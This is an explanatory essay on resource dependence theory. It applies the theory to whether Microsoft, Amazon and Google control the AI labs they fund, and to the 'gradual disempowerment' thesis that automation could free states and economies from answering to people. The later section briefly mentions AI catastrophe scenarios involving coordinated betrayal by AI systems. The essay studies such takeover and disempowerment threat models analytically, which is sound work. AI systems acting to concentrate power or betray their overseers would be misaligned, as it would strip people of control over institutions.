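# Resource dependence theory, AI labs, and institutions after automation

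## What resource dependence theory says and how it has fared in tests

Resource dependence theory explains an organization's behavior by looking at who controls the resources it needs. Companies, hospitals and charities need money, materials, information and some public acceptance. They get most of these from other organizations, which can attach conditions. Pfeffer and Salancik gave the theory its standard form in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that when firms merge or share directors, the reason often has more to do with power than with efficiency, the explanation given by rival economic accounts. The same reasoning now bears on two disputes about artificial intelligence: whether the cloud companies that fund and host AI labs control them, and whether institutions would keep answering to people whose labor they no longer need.

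### Power as the reverse of dependence

The core idea is older than the book. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without adding over whom. Power, he argued, belongs to a relation between two parties. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can grant or withhold. It falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and Emerson set the two equal:

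P_ab = D_ba

Here P_ab is A's power over B, and D_ba is B's dependence on A. A home builder who badly wants a house depends on a lender, but less so if others will also lend. Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A asks for something B would rather not do, so the absence of open conflict is not evidence that A lacks power.

A usually needs something from B as well, so a second equation, P_ba = D_ab, gives B's power over A. The pair's power imbalance is the difference between the two dependences, and its mutual dependence is their sum. (Emerson used the average, which he called cohesion.) If dependence is scored from 0 to 10, a pair scoring 9 and 8 has an imbalance of 1 and a mutual dependence of 17, while a pair scoring 9 and 1 has an imbalance of 8 and a mutual dependence of 10. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, illustrate two-way dependence with General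 Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not readily buy car bodies in volume anywhere else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors.

Emerson thought lopsided relations were unstable because they tempt the stronger party to use its advantage, and he identified four changes that would balance them. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party offers, or find another source. The stronger party can come to value what the weaker party offers, or lose its alternatives. Workers bring about the last change when they form a union, an example from Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*.

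### From persons to organizations

Pfeffer and Salancik applied this account to organizations and gave it terms that researchers could measure. The magnitude of exchange is the share of an organization's total inputs or outputs that one exchange accounts for. Steel, for example, makes up a larger share of a carmaker's inputs than of a computer maker's. Criticality, which is separate from magnitude, depends on whether the organization could keep functioning without the resource or without the market for its product. A bakery may spend one percent of its budget on yeast, but it would have no bread to sell without it.

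A resource's criticality alone does not give its supplier power over the buyer. If a dozen wholesalers stock yeast, the bakery can ignore any one of them. Dependence is high when a resource is important and control of it is concentrated, meaning there are few alternative sources. Even then, an organization has no trouble while the supply is steady and ample, and becomes vulnerable only when the supply might change.

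There are several ways to control a resource. The simplest is possession, as when an expert has knowledge that nobody else has, or a firm owns a mine and the courts uphold its title. Another is control of access. A secretary who decides who sees the boss has influence without owning anything. People who use a resource also have some control over it, which is why workers can slow down machines that belong to their employer. Finally, a government or regulator can make and enforce rules on who may own, allocate or use the resource. In every case, control requires discretion. Jaquette points out that every organization needs electricity, but an electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it.

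The book also went beyond Emerson's focus on two parties. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, regard its most distinctive contribution as the idea that an organization's environment consists of other organizations with their own aims and conflicting demands. No organization can satisfy all of these demands. Managers must also notice a demand before they can act on it, and outsiders must be able to judge whether they got what they asked for. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, counts this attention to perception and the move beyond two parties as the main extensions of Emerson's work.

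### The ten conditions for external control

Pfeffer and Salancik drew these ideas together in a list. An organization will comply with an outsider's demand, on their account, if:

1. It knows about the demand.
2. It gets some resource from the outsider.
3. That resource is critical to its operation, or an important part of it.
4. The outsider controls who gets the resource or how they use it, and the organization has no other source.
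5. The organization does not itself control something critical to the outsider.
6. The outsider can see what the organization does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Complying does not conflict with the demands of others on whom the organization also depends.
8. The organization does not control what the outsider demands or how the outsider words it.
9. The organization is able to do what the outsider asks.
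10. The organization wants to survive.

A hypothetical bakery shows how much one of the ten conditions can matter. It makes 10,000 loaves a week and sells 6,000 of them to a supermarket chain. Each loaf sells for $2.00 and costs $1.20 in flour and wages, and fixed costs are $5,000 a week, so the bakery earns $3,000 a week. The chain demands 30 cents off every loaf it buys. Giving in would cut the bakery's weekly profit by $1,800, to $1,200. Refusing would mean losing the chain and selling only the other 4,000 loaves, for a weekly loss of $1,800. If all ten conditions hold, the bakery gives in.

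If only the fourth changes, and a second chain offers to take the 6,000 loaves at $1.90, refusing leaves the bakery with $2,400, twice what it would keep by complying. The first chain's demand then fails, even though it still buys 60 percent of the output. The first chain keeps a little power, because the bakery would accept any discount below 10 cents a loaf rather than switch. That limit is Emerson's "resistance" expressed in money, since the stronger party can extract no more than the weaker one would lose by switching to its next best option.

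The sixth condition can fail even when dependence remains just as high. If the chain has no rival and demands organic flour but cannot tell it from ordinary flour, the bakery can agree and keep using ordinary flour.

### Responses to dependence

Nienhüser explains that an organization that complies with a demand invites more demands, because outsiders treat a past success as a sign that the next demand will succeed too. Some of the tactics in the book change only appearances, such as hiding a controversial action or pretending to comply. Others change the dependence itself, and Davis and Cobb rank these by how much freedom the organization gives up.

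An organization gives up the least autonomy by finding alternatives. A manufacturer that keeps a second supplier gives up none, and growing large can have a similar effect. Joining a trade association means giving up more, but it brings information and some coordination with other firms. An alliance or joint venture ties the organization more closely to the one it depends on, through shared research, licensing or a minority investment.

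Co-optation goes further by giving the outsider a place in the organization's governance, typically a seat on the board, in the hope that the outsider will have a stake in its survival. Pfeffer and Salancik took the idea from the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation. A startup does the same when it offers a venture capitalist a board seat to keep its funding. The risk is that the outsider gains a say in the organization's decisions.

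Merger is the most constraining response. A firm can buy its supplier or customer to absorb the dependence, buy a competitor to gain bargaining power, or buy into an unrelated business to depend less on any one partner.

Firms that cannot reduce their dependence on others may instead try to change their surroundings through political action, such as lobbying for a new regulation or the repeal of an old one. Davis and Cobb describe a large Michigan real estate firm that faced an unwanted out-of-state takeover bid. The firm turned to the state legislature, which passed a law to prevent the takeover.

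### Tests of the theory

Two studies in the book bear directly on compliance. In one, Pfeffer asked Israeli managers how much return they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. The larger the share of a firm's sales that went to the government, the more its manager was willing to give up. The question was hypothetical, so the answers show only what managers said they would do. In the other, Salancik examined how US defense contractors replied to women seeking employment when the law required affirmative action. Contractors that depended more on the government sent more favorable replies, and the correlation was strong. The replies are evidence about conduct, but they don't show whether the contractors hired the women.

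Later studies found similar results. Nienhüser reports a survey by Saidel of more than 80 non-profit organizations and 73 state agencies, which found that organizations controlling more important resources had more influence. Provan and Skinner found that dealers who depended more on their suppliers behaved less opportunistically toward them.

Mergers have drawn more attention. Pfeffer's 1972 study found that firms merged more often across industries that traded heavily with each other. Within an industry, mergers were most common at medium concentration. The explanation is that firms in an industry with few competitors can anticipate one another without merging, while a merger in a crowded industry gains little leverage. Finkelstein repeated the analysis in 1997, found nearly identical correlations for the original period, and extended the data to 1992.

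Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, then found that Pfeffer and Salancik had mistakenly combined power imbalance and mutual dependence into a single notion of interdependence. Casciaro and Piskorski measured the two separately in mergers among US public companies from 1985 to 2000, and found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely while power imbalance made them less likely. A weak firm has good reason to merge with the partner that dominates it, but the partner profits from the existing arrangement and has little reason to agree, so a lopsided dependence can last a long time. Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarize the argument as one about motive and ability: both kinds of dependence give the weaker firm a motive, but only mutual dependence helps it overcome the stronger firm's resistance.

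The broadest test is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) combines 157 tests according to the published article, or 147 studies according to the accepted manuscript, which is the source of the figures below. The paper examines whether dependence leads firms to form ties with other organizations or bring production in-house, and whether these steps make firms more autonomous and more legitimate in the eyes of outsiders. The coefficients control for a firm's age, size and earlier ties.

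| Arrangement | Link from dependence to forming it | Link from it to autonomy | Link from it to legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directors (board interlocks) | .08 | .19 | .13 |
| Alliances | .08 | .21 | .45 |
| Joint ventures | .07 | none | .14 |
| Making the input in-house | .15 | .04 | none |
| Mergers and acquisitions | .09 | none | .12 |

"None" marks coefficients that were not statistically significant. Alliances increased autonomy the most and mergers had no measurable effect on it, which fits the advice to choose the least constraining response that will do. But the effects are small. The simple correlations between dependence and forming an arrangement run from .08 to .17, so dependence accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in whether organizations form any given type. Drees and Heugens acknowledge this but reply that rival theories of organizations do no better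 in comparable meta-analyses.

They also found the same average correlation, .10, for power imbalance and for mutual dependence. This doesn't contradict Casciaro and Piskorski's result, which concerns only mergers, because the averages cover every kind of arrangement. Law mattered too. After the US government issued new merger guidelines in 1992, dependence became a stronger predictor of alliances, joint ventures and shared directors, and mergers performed worse.

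These coefficients measure what firms do about their dependence, not whether they carry out a specific demand. Evidence on the latter remains much more limited.

### Criticisms and replies

Davis and Cobb object that the book's data on mergers and shared directors described whole industries, and a pattern that holds for groups need not hold for their members. A classic 1950 study showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than native citizens. The book reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries. But sharing directors between competitors has been illegal in the United States since 1914, and Davis and Cobb found no true cases among individual firms. The book probably reported this pattern because its industry categories were too broad. A single code for chemicals covered Dow, the drug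 maker Merck and the cosmetics company Avon.

Studies of individual firms and executives have since answered part of this. Hillman found more former politicians on the boards of firms in heavily regulated industries. Davis's 1996 work suggested that major buyers and suppliers rarely shared directors. Westphal and colleagues later found that executives used a less formal tie, rebuilding broken friendships with executives at companies their own firm depended on. Davis and Cobb conclude that the theory was right about firms' motive but wrong about how they acted on it. They accept that some of its tactics are dated, and think that diversifying or co-opting suppliers through board seats would now do most firms more harm than good.

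Pfeffer himself also complained, in 2003, that the theory had shrunk to a "metaphorical statement about organizations". Casciaro and Piskorski called it "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research". Wry and colleagues read all 1,772 articles in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that 1,442 did not try to engage with its argument. Only 88 tested it. Those tests mostly supported it, though results were mixed on which firms share directors. So researchers neglected the theory without refuting it, and Wry and colleagues add that much of it survived under other names, especially in institutional theory, which concerns why organizations come to resemble one another. Citation counts are poor evidence either way. Davis and Cobb suggest, half in jest, that the book owed its fame to Stanford's hold over journals and textbooks,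 as the theory would predict.

Pfeffer and Salancik listed many ways an organization can react to outside pressure, but as Nienhüser notes, they gave no systematic account of when it will comply and when it will resist. This is the theory's most serious gap, and later studies have filled in parts of it. Beckman and colleagues found that firms deepen their existing ties when the whole industry faces the same uncertainty, and look for new partners when the uncertainty is specific to them. Katila and colleagues studied young US technology firms that took investment from established corporations, which might steal their ideas. The young firms accepted such investors when they badly needed money or managerial help, and when they had some way to protect what they knew.

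## Whether Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the AI labs they fund and host

OpenAI and Anthropic struck much the same bargain as the young firms in Katila's study, but on a far larger scale. Both are AI labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. They need vast amounts of compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run those models. They got much of it, along with money, from cloud companies that also sell their own models. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Observers disagree about whether these deals give the cloud companies control of the labs.

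### The argument that the partners are in control

The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the cloud companies benefit whatever happens to the labs. They would profit from controlling the supply of compute if it stays scarce, and if models become cheaper to run, their costs would fall while demand grows. The institute says OpenAI got cloud services at a fraction of the cost, and in return Microsoft locked it into billions of dollars of cloud purchases and took a share of its future revenue. It cites the US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on how Microsoft recovers its investment through revenue sharing and circular spending, in which a lab spends an investor's money on the investor's own cloud.

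*The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch organization that studies multinational companies, examines the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups. Eleven used Nvidia's chips, ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. Few had found alternatives. Aleph Alpha built a modest data center of its own, and Elon Musk used his ownership of X and Tesla to get chips for xAI. Platforms matter because they determine what customers can easily buy. When the European Parliament wanted a model for its historical archives, a procurement agreement tied the EU institutions to Amazon, so it chose Anthropic's Claude from the models on Amazon's cloud.

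Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari make the academic version of the argument in *Big AI* (2024). They studied the three companies' investments and full range of cloud products, and found that each company had built infrastructure, models and applications into its cloud. They also cite a 2023 estimate that Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud market, Microsoft 22 percent and Google 11 percent.

These figures establish that control of compute is concentrated across the industry. They don't establish that any one lab lacks alternatives.

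### The argument that dependence runs both ways

In *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), the law firm BCLP compares the two largest partnerships and says the partners in each depend on each other. It notes that OpenAI accepted close ties to a single partner that is also becoming a competitor, while Microsoft acquired an economic interest in OpenAI's success. Even the AI Now Institute grants that these partnerships are moving from exclusivity toward mutual dependence, though it thinks Microsoft keeps its advantage in selling and deploying the models.

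The labs have also found other sources of money. OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It therefore no longer needs Microsoft's capital the way it did as a research lab in 2019.

Compute is harder to replace. BCLP points out that engineers tune a family of models to particular chips and software, so moving the models elsewhere takes a lot of work and may hurt performance. Renegotiating an exclusivity clause doesn't remove this dependence.

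### How the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI changed

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, had a headline value of $1 billion. The original agreement barred OpenAI from using other clouds, and Microsoft received the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's GPT models through its own cloud, Azure. According to SOMO, a later revision let OpenAI use another cloud only when Microsoft declined to provide the service.

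In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft then held about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library, and had paid in $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of the year. It gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute, the news site Parameter reported, and received more business in exchange. Microsoft told investors that OpenAI had contracted for another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights would last until artificial general intelligence (AGI), or through 2030, and its rights to models and products would last through 2032.

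The exclusivity ended six months later. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve all its products through any cloud. Microsoft kept its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

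Each revision gave OpenAI more alternatives, but OpenAI gave something in return. It placed the $250 billion order with Microsoft in the same agreement that reduced Microsoft's control over OpenAI's choice of cloud provider.

### The imbalance in one quarter

Accounts for July to September 2026 give a rough measure of each side's dependence. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue that quarter at $10 billion as well, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Adding the loss to the revenue gives costs of $20.9 billion, so Microsoft's $10 billion is equivalent to 48 percent of OpenAI's costs.

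That estimate assumes that OpenAI recorded as costs, in the same quarter, everything Microsoft recorded as revenue from it. The assumption would fail if OpenAI paid in advance or recorded any of the spending as an asset. The adjusted loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Including that pay raises OpenAI's costs to $23.5 billion and lowers Microsoft's share of them to 43 percent.

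Some of the $10 billion is also revenue sharing rather than payment for compute. The AI Now Institute puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent. If that rate applied to all $10 billion, then $2 billion was revenue sharing and about $8 billion, or 38 percent of adjusted costs, paid for services. Microsoft has not published the split, so the figures support only a rough estimate of two-fifths to a half of adjusted costs.

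OpenAI therefore depends on Microsoft about four times as much as Microsoft depends on OpenAI, measured by magnitude of exchange. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of costs and the other is a share of sales. The payments have grown since exclusivity ended. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, an average of $6 billion a quarter.

Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI looks larger within its AI business. 杨, in *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%*, used a Bloomberg estimate to put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue for that fiscal year at about 70 percent. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, according to Prior (2026) in *Foreign Policy Journal*. Losing OpenAI would damage Microsoft's growth and its standing with investors, but Microsoft could keep operating. If OpenAI lost a large part of its compute, it could not run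 its products unless another cloud had the capacity to take over.

### The ten conditions applied to OpenAI

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map such ties among about 9,700 organizations, on the premise that dependence creates power. The map cannot show whether organizations comply with their suppliers' demands. Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for external control address compliance directly, and the table applies them to an imagined demand by Microsoft that OpenAI postpone a new model. The table is an interpretation of the contracts and accounts above, not a finding from any study.

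| Condition | Microsoft and OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI knows about the demand | Holds |
| OpenAI gets a resource from Microsoft | Holds |
| The resource is critical or a large part of operations | Holds |
| Microsoft controls the resource and OpenAI has no other source | Weaker since April 2026 |
| OpenAI controls nothing critical to Microsoft | Doubtful |
| Microsoft can judge compliance | Holds for a release, less clearly for research |
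| Complying does not conflict with others' demands | Doubtful, since customers and other investors may want the model |
| OpenAI does not control what Microsoft demands or its wording | Probably holds |
| OpenAI is able to comply | Holds |
| OpenAI wants to survive | Holds |

Most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth rows. Permission to use any cloud doesn't guarantee OpenAI capacity there, and its $250 billion order commits it to Azure for years. But a long contract also binds the seller. Microsoft, like the electric company that cannot simply refuse to sell, has leverage only where its contracts leave it discretion.

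Microsoft has also been reducing its own dependence on OpenAI. Its license protects its access to OpenAI's models through 2032. It has begun selling its own MAI models to customers such as Shutterstock and WPP, and it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to cut its costs. But its shareholding makes it more dependent on OpenAI. Investments in OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the last quarter of 2025, so a demand that hurt OpenAI would also hurt Microsoft.

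On this reading, Microsoft can win concessions that OpenAI would rather make than move to other clouds, as the supermarket chain could with the bakery. The theory gives little reason to expect OpenAI to comply with demands it would rather move to avoid.

### The firing of Sam Altman

The one open crisis in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard the news a minute before the public did, according to *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). OpenAI's charter gave the directors a duty to humanity, not to shareholders, and investors could not vote them out.

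Nadella then agreed to hire Altman and offered a job to anyone else who wanted to leave. More than 700 of about 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Within days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

The board's legal authority let it act without Microsoft's consent, but was not enough to make the decision last. One explanation is money. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, expected the side with the money to win, as it usually does. She quoted the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who asked what the board would gain by controlling OpenAI if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft. Confino thought the power to withhold compute gave Microsoft even more leverage, but reported no threat to use it.

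However, Levine's argument depends on the staff as much as on Microsoft. The board could not replace the knowledge and labor of 700 people. This gave the staff leverage, but such leverage lasts only as long as the lab needs them. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible by offering them jobs at a company with the compute to continue the work. Because the employees and Microsoft pressed for the same outcome, the crisis cannot show which of them could have prevailed alone. A dispute between the two would be a better test.

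The crisis may also have been partly about safety. Confino relays a *New York Times* report that Ilya Sutskever, a director, worried that Altman was bringing products to market too fast without considering the risks. Sutskever later supported Altman's return. If that worry drove the firing, pressure from staff and investors reversed a decision about safety. But the board gave no details at the time, and the episode is weak evidence that Microsoft wanted a different safety policy.

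### Anthropic's several suppliers

Anthropic has avoided relying on one partner to the same degree. It made Amazon its primary cloud provider in 2023 and later its primary training partner, and Amazon has invested $8 billion. But Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Nvidia. BCLP calls this "managed dependence". Amazon has no rights to Anthropic's intellectual property comparable to Microsoft's license, and it acts mainly as a supplier and distributor. It does get early access to Anthropic's models for its cloud customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told SOMO that the companies had agreed to this separately from the investment.

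Anthropic's governance also suggests that its funders have limited control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the document the company filed before selling shares to the public and concluded that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The company also had $131 billion on hand, which weakens any threat to withhold capital.

Anthropic has nevertheless taken on compute commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. Its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they have made no matching promise.

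Spreading these obligations over several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms, but the lab still has to grow revenue fast enough to pay them all for compute. That pressure could affect how quickly it releases models even if no partner asks for anything, though the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial ambition.

### Whether leverage has changed what the labs do

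Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have shaped where OpenAI sells its products, through the exclusivity that ended in April 2026 and the rule that products reach Azure first. The kind of control that worries critics would be influence over safety, the lab's mission, or whether to release a model at all.

The best evidence concerns OpenAI's mission. While OpenAI was trying to convert to a for-profit company, the AI Now Institute judged that Microsoft could effectively block the change. OpenAI's board, in turn, had a clause that would let it shut Microsoft out of the lab's most advanced technology. OpenAI got its restructuring, and Microsoft got its stake, the Azure order and longer rights. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments no longer depend on its technological progress. Microsoft probably won concessions in exchange for accepting the restructuring. But OpenAI wanted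 the restructuring, so it is hard to say that Microsoft imposed a mission on it.

None of the evidence above shows a cloud partner changing a lab's decision about safety. Such influence could still exist, because a partner's requests would be private and a lab might avoid plans it expected the partner to oppose. Internal records of a lab dropping a test or delaying a model at a partner's request would be much stronger evidence of control than another count of suppliers.

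Some evidence from university science suggests that research choices vary with the form of support. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, compared the funding and use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, across 104,226 papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from industry were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models, from a baseline of about 82 percent. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or allocations of supercomputer time were slightly more likely to use them. A likely reason is that donated chips can run any model, while credits work only on one vendor's platform, so the vendor can influence which models researchers use without demanding anything.

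The result is fragile. The gap halves after controlling for model size, and it shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant among papers with complete data on authors' countries. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. The study measures associations, and it covers scientists who use models, not the labs that build them.

The clear case of an outsider overriding a lab's decision to release a model involves the US government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for government access to models before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, a US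 publication on law and national security, called the outcome a licensing system in practice. It also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

This was control through rules, and the resource was legal permission to offer a model. Anthropic could buy chips from several companies, but only the Commerce Department could grant that permission.

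## The argument that institutions stop answering to people once labor is automated

The Commerce Department could overrule Anthropic because a government makes the law and has people to enforce it. But a government also depends on others for things like taxes, soldiers and officials who carry out its decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is a large part of why governments serve their citizens, and that AI could remove it. They make the same argument about the economy and culture.

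The argument is that people lose influence little by little as AI becomes the more competitive choice for one role after another. *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, includes decision making, art and companionship among those roles, as well as paid work. This gradual loss requires neither a jump in AI capabilities nor a coordinated betrayal by AI systems, one of which causes a sudden loss of control in most accounts of an AI catastrophe.

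### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. States, economies and other large social systems now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' need for human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labor and thought, both influences weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
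4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several fail together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The paper calls the deliberate acts explicit alignment and the need for human labor and thought implicit alignment. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Drago and Laine (2025) give everyday examples in *The Intelligence Curse*. A state funded by taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. Silicon Valley companies have offered free meals and laundry because they needed programmers who could easily work elsewhere. These incentives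 work even if the state or company doesn't care about the people who benefit.

The third claim is the crucial one, but it is less obvious for voting than for work, since automation doesn't take away anyone's vote. Election results still have to be enforced, and today a government that ignored one would have to worry that officials, soldiers and taxpayers would stop cooperating. If it no longer needed their cooperation, the vote's effect would depend much more on the government's willingness to honor it.

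### What the state would no longer need

Most of a typical state's revenue now comes from taxes on people's wages and on what they buy with them. Automation would replace much of this revenue with taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Drago and Laine report that in 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries to become similarly reliant on a few sources of revenue. Workers would lose the power to hurt the state by withholding taxable work, and the state would lose a financial reason to educate them. It would then resemble a rentier state, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil revenue.

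Rulers depend on security forces for obedience as well as labor. If troops refuse an order to fire on a crowd, the regime can fall. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance could replace the troops and informers. Soldiers would then be unable to block a crackdown by refusing orders, and everyone else would find it harder to threaten a revolt.

Drago and Laine borrow a historical parallel from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI weapons could concentrate power again if only a few can afford the best ones, but cheap drones could have the opposite effect.

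Officials use judgment when they apply the law. A tax inspector can overlook an honest mistake, and a clerk can delay an unjust order or leak it to a newspaper. Officials also live under the rules they enforce. An AI system could apply the same rules to millions of cases exactly as its operators instruct. Citizens would lose the officials who might have resisted on their behalf, and would find it harder to contest decisions that no person made or fully understands.

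### The economy and culture

People have influence in the economy as both workers and customers. The paper puts consumer spending at about 70 percent of US GDP and labor's share of income at about 60 percent. If labor's share fell to 10 percent, households could maintain their spending only by drawing on profits, rents, savings or government payments. People with few assets would then have little say in what companies make. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually bypass human consumers, with companies selling energy, land and computing to one another.

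Workers also restrain their employers from inside, by refusing to do harmful work or reporting it. A company that values this restraint could keep its human staff, but cheaper and faster automated rivals would pressure it to automate too.

Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to spread less. AI systems that write, recommend and keep people company could spread ideas without that check. These systems could also change what people want, including how much they mind losing influence.

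### Why one institution may not rescue another

Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money could keep people comfortable, but it would also reverse the dependence between people and the state. Workers' taxes help fund the state today, whereas people living on state payments would need the state and give it little that it needs. The state would also not be free to set the payments as it liked, because it would depend on the AI companies for revenue. Drago and Laine expect that a country taxing these companies heavily to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

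Voters might still force the state to act, but by then AI systems would be helping to form their opinions. Each remedy relies on an institution that automation is also weakening.

Payments of this kind bear on the paper's distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of income and influence shrinks even if their living standards rise. Drago and Laine describe the best case as a much richer but more unequal and static Norway, where everyone lives well and almost nobody without capital can change anything. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He called these figures guesses.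 Even if wages did fall that far, people could still live on other income.

Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because comfortable people without leverage have no way to defend their comfort. They may also be unable to regain that leverage. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) cite several theories in which people who give up too much decision-making may lose the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to reclaim it. Moon and Boudreaux also point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure this erosion, so nobody can yet say how close any country is to that point.

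### The conditions for external control, applied to citizens

Kulveit and colleagues do not draw on Pfeffer and Salancik, but their argument follows the same logic. The table interprets their argument by treating the state as the organization and workers as the outsiders making a demand. It does not come from the paper.

| Condition | While the state needs workers | After automation |
|---|---|---|
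| The state gets a resource from workers | Holds: taxes, soldiers, officials | Barely holds |
| The resource is critical or a large part of operations | Holds | Fails, unless a few human jobs remain essential |
| Workers control it and the state has no other source | Holds if they act together | Fails, since AI is another source |
| The state controls nothing critical to workers | Holds in part | Fails if they live on state payments |
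| Workers can judge compliance | Often holds | Weaker if AI systems make the decisions |
| Complying does not conflict with others' demands | Varies | Weaker if AI companies pay most of the taxes |
| The state does not control what workers demand | Mostly holds | Doubtful if the state uses AI to shape opinion |

The state would no longer need workers in order to survive, but the other three conditions would still hold. It would know what workers want, be able to provide it and want to survive.

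Forming a union would no longer restore the balance, because the employer can use AI instead of workers, and a union cannot recruit AI. The imbalance might also last, since the stronger side would have little reason to end it, as with the dominant firms in Casciaro and Piskorski's study.

A hypothetical state shows the size of the change. It collects $10 billion a month in taxes, $8 billion of it from wages, and has $6 billion in reserve. Its unions demand a pension increase that would cost $2 billion in total, and threaten a general strike that would stop all wages for a month. The strike would cost the state $8 billion, four times as much as the pension increase, and the reserve would cover the lost revenue for only about three weeks, so the state agrees to the increase.

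After automation, the state still collects $10 billion a month, but only $1 billion of it comes from wages. The same strike would now cost the state $1 billion, half the cost of the pensions, and the reserve would last six months, so the state refuses. The most the unions could extract by threatening a month-long strike has fallen from $8 billion to $1 billion.

| | Wages supply 80% of revenue | Wages supply 10% of revenue |
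|---|---|---|
| Cost of a month's strike | $8 billion | $1 billion |
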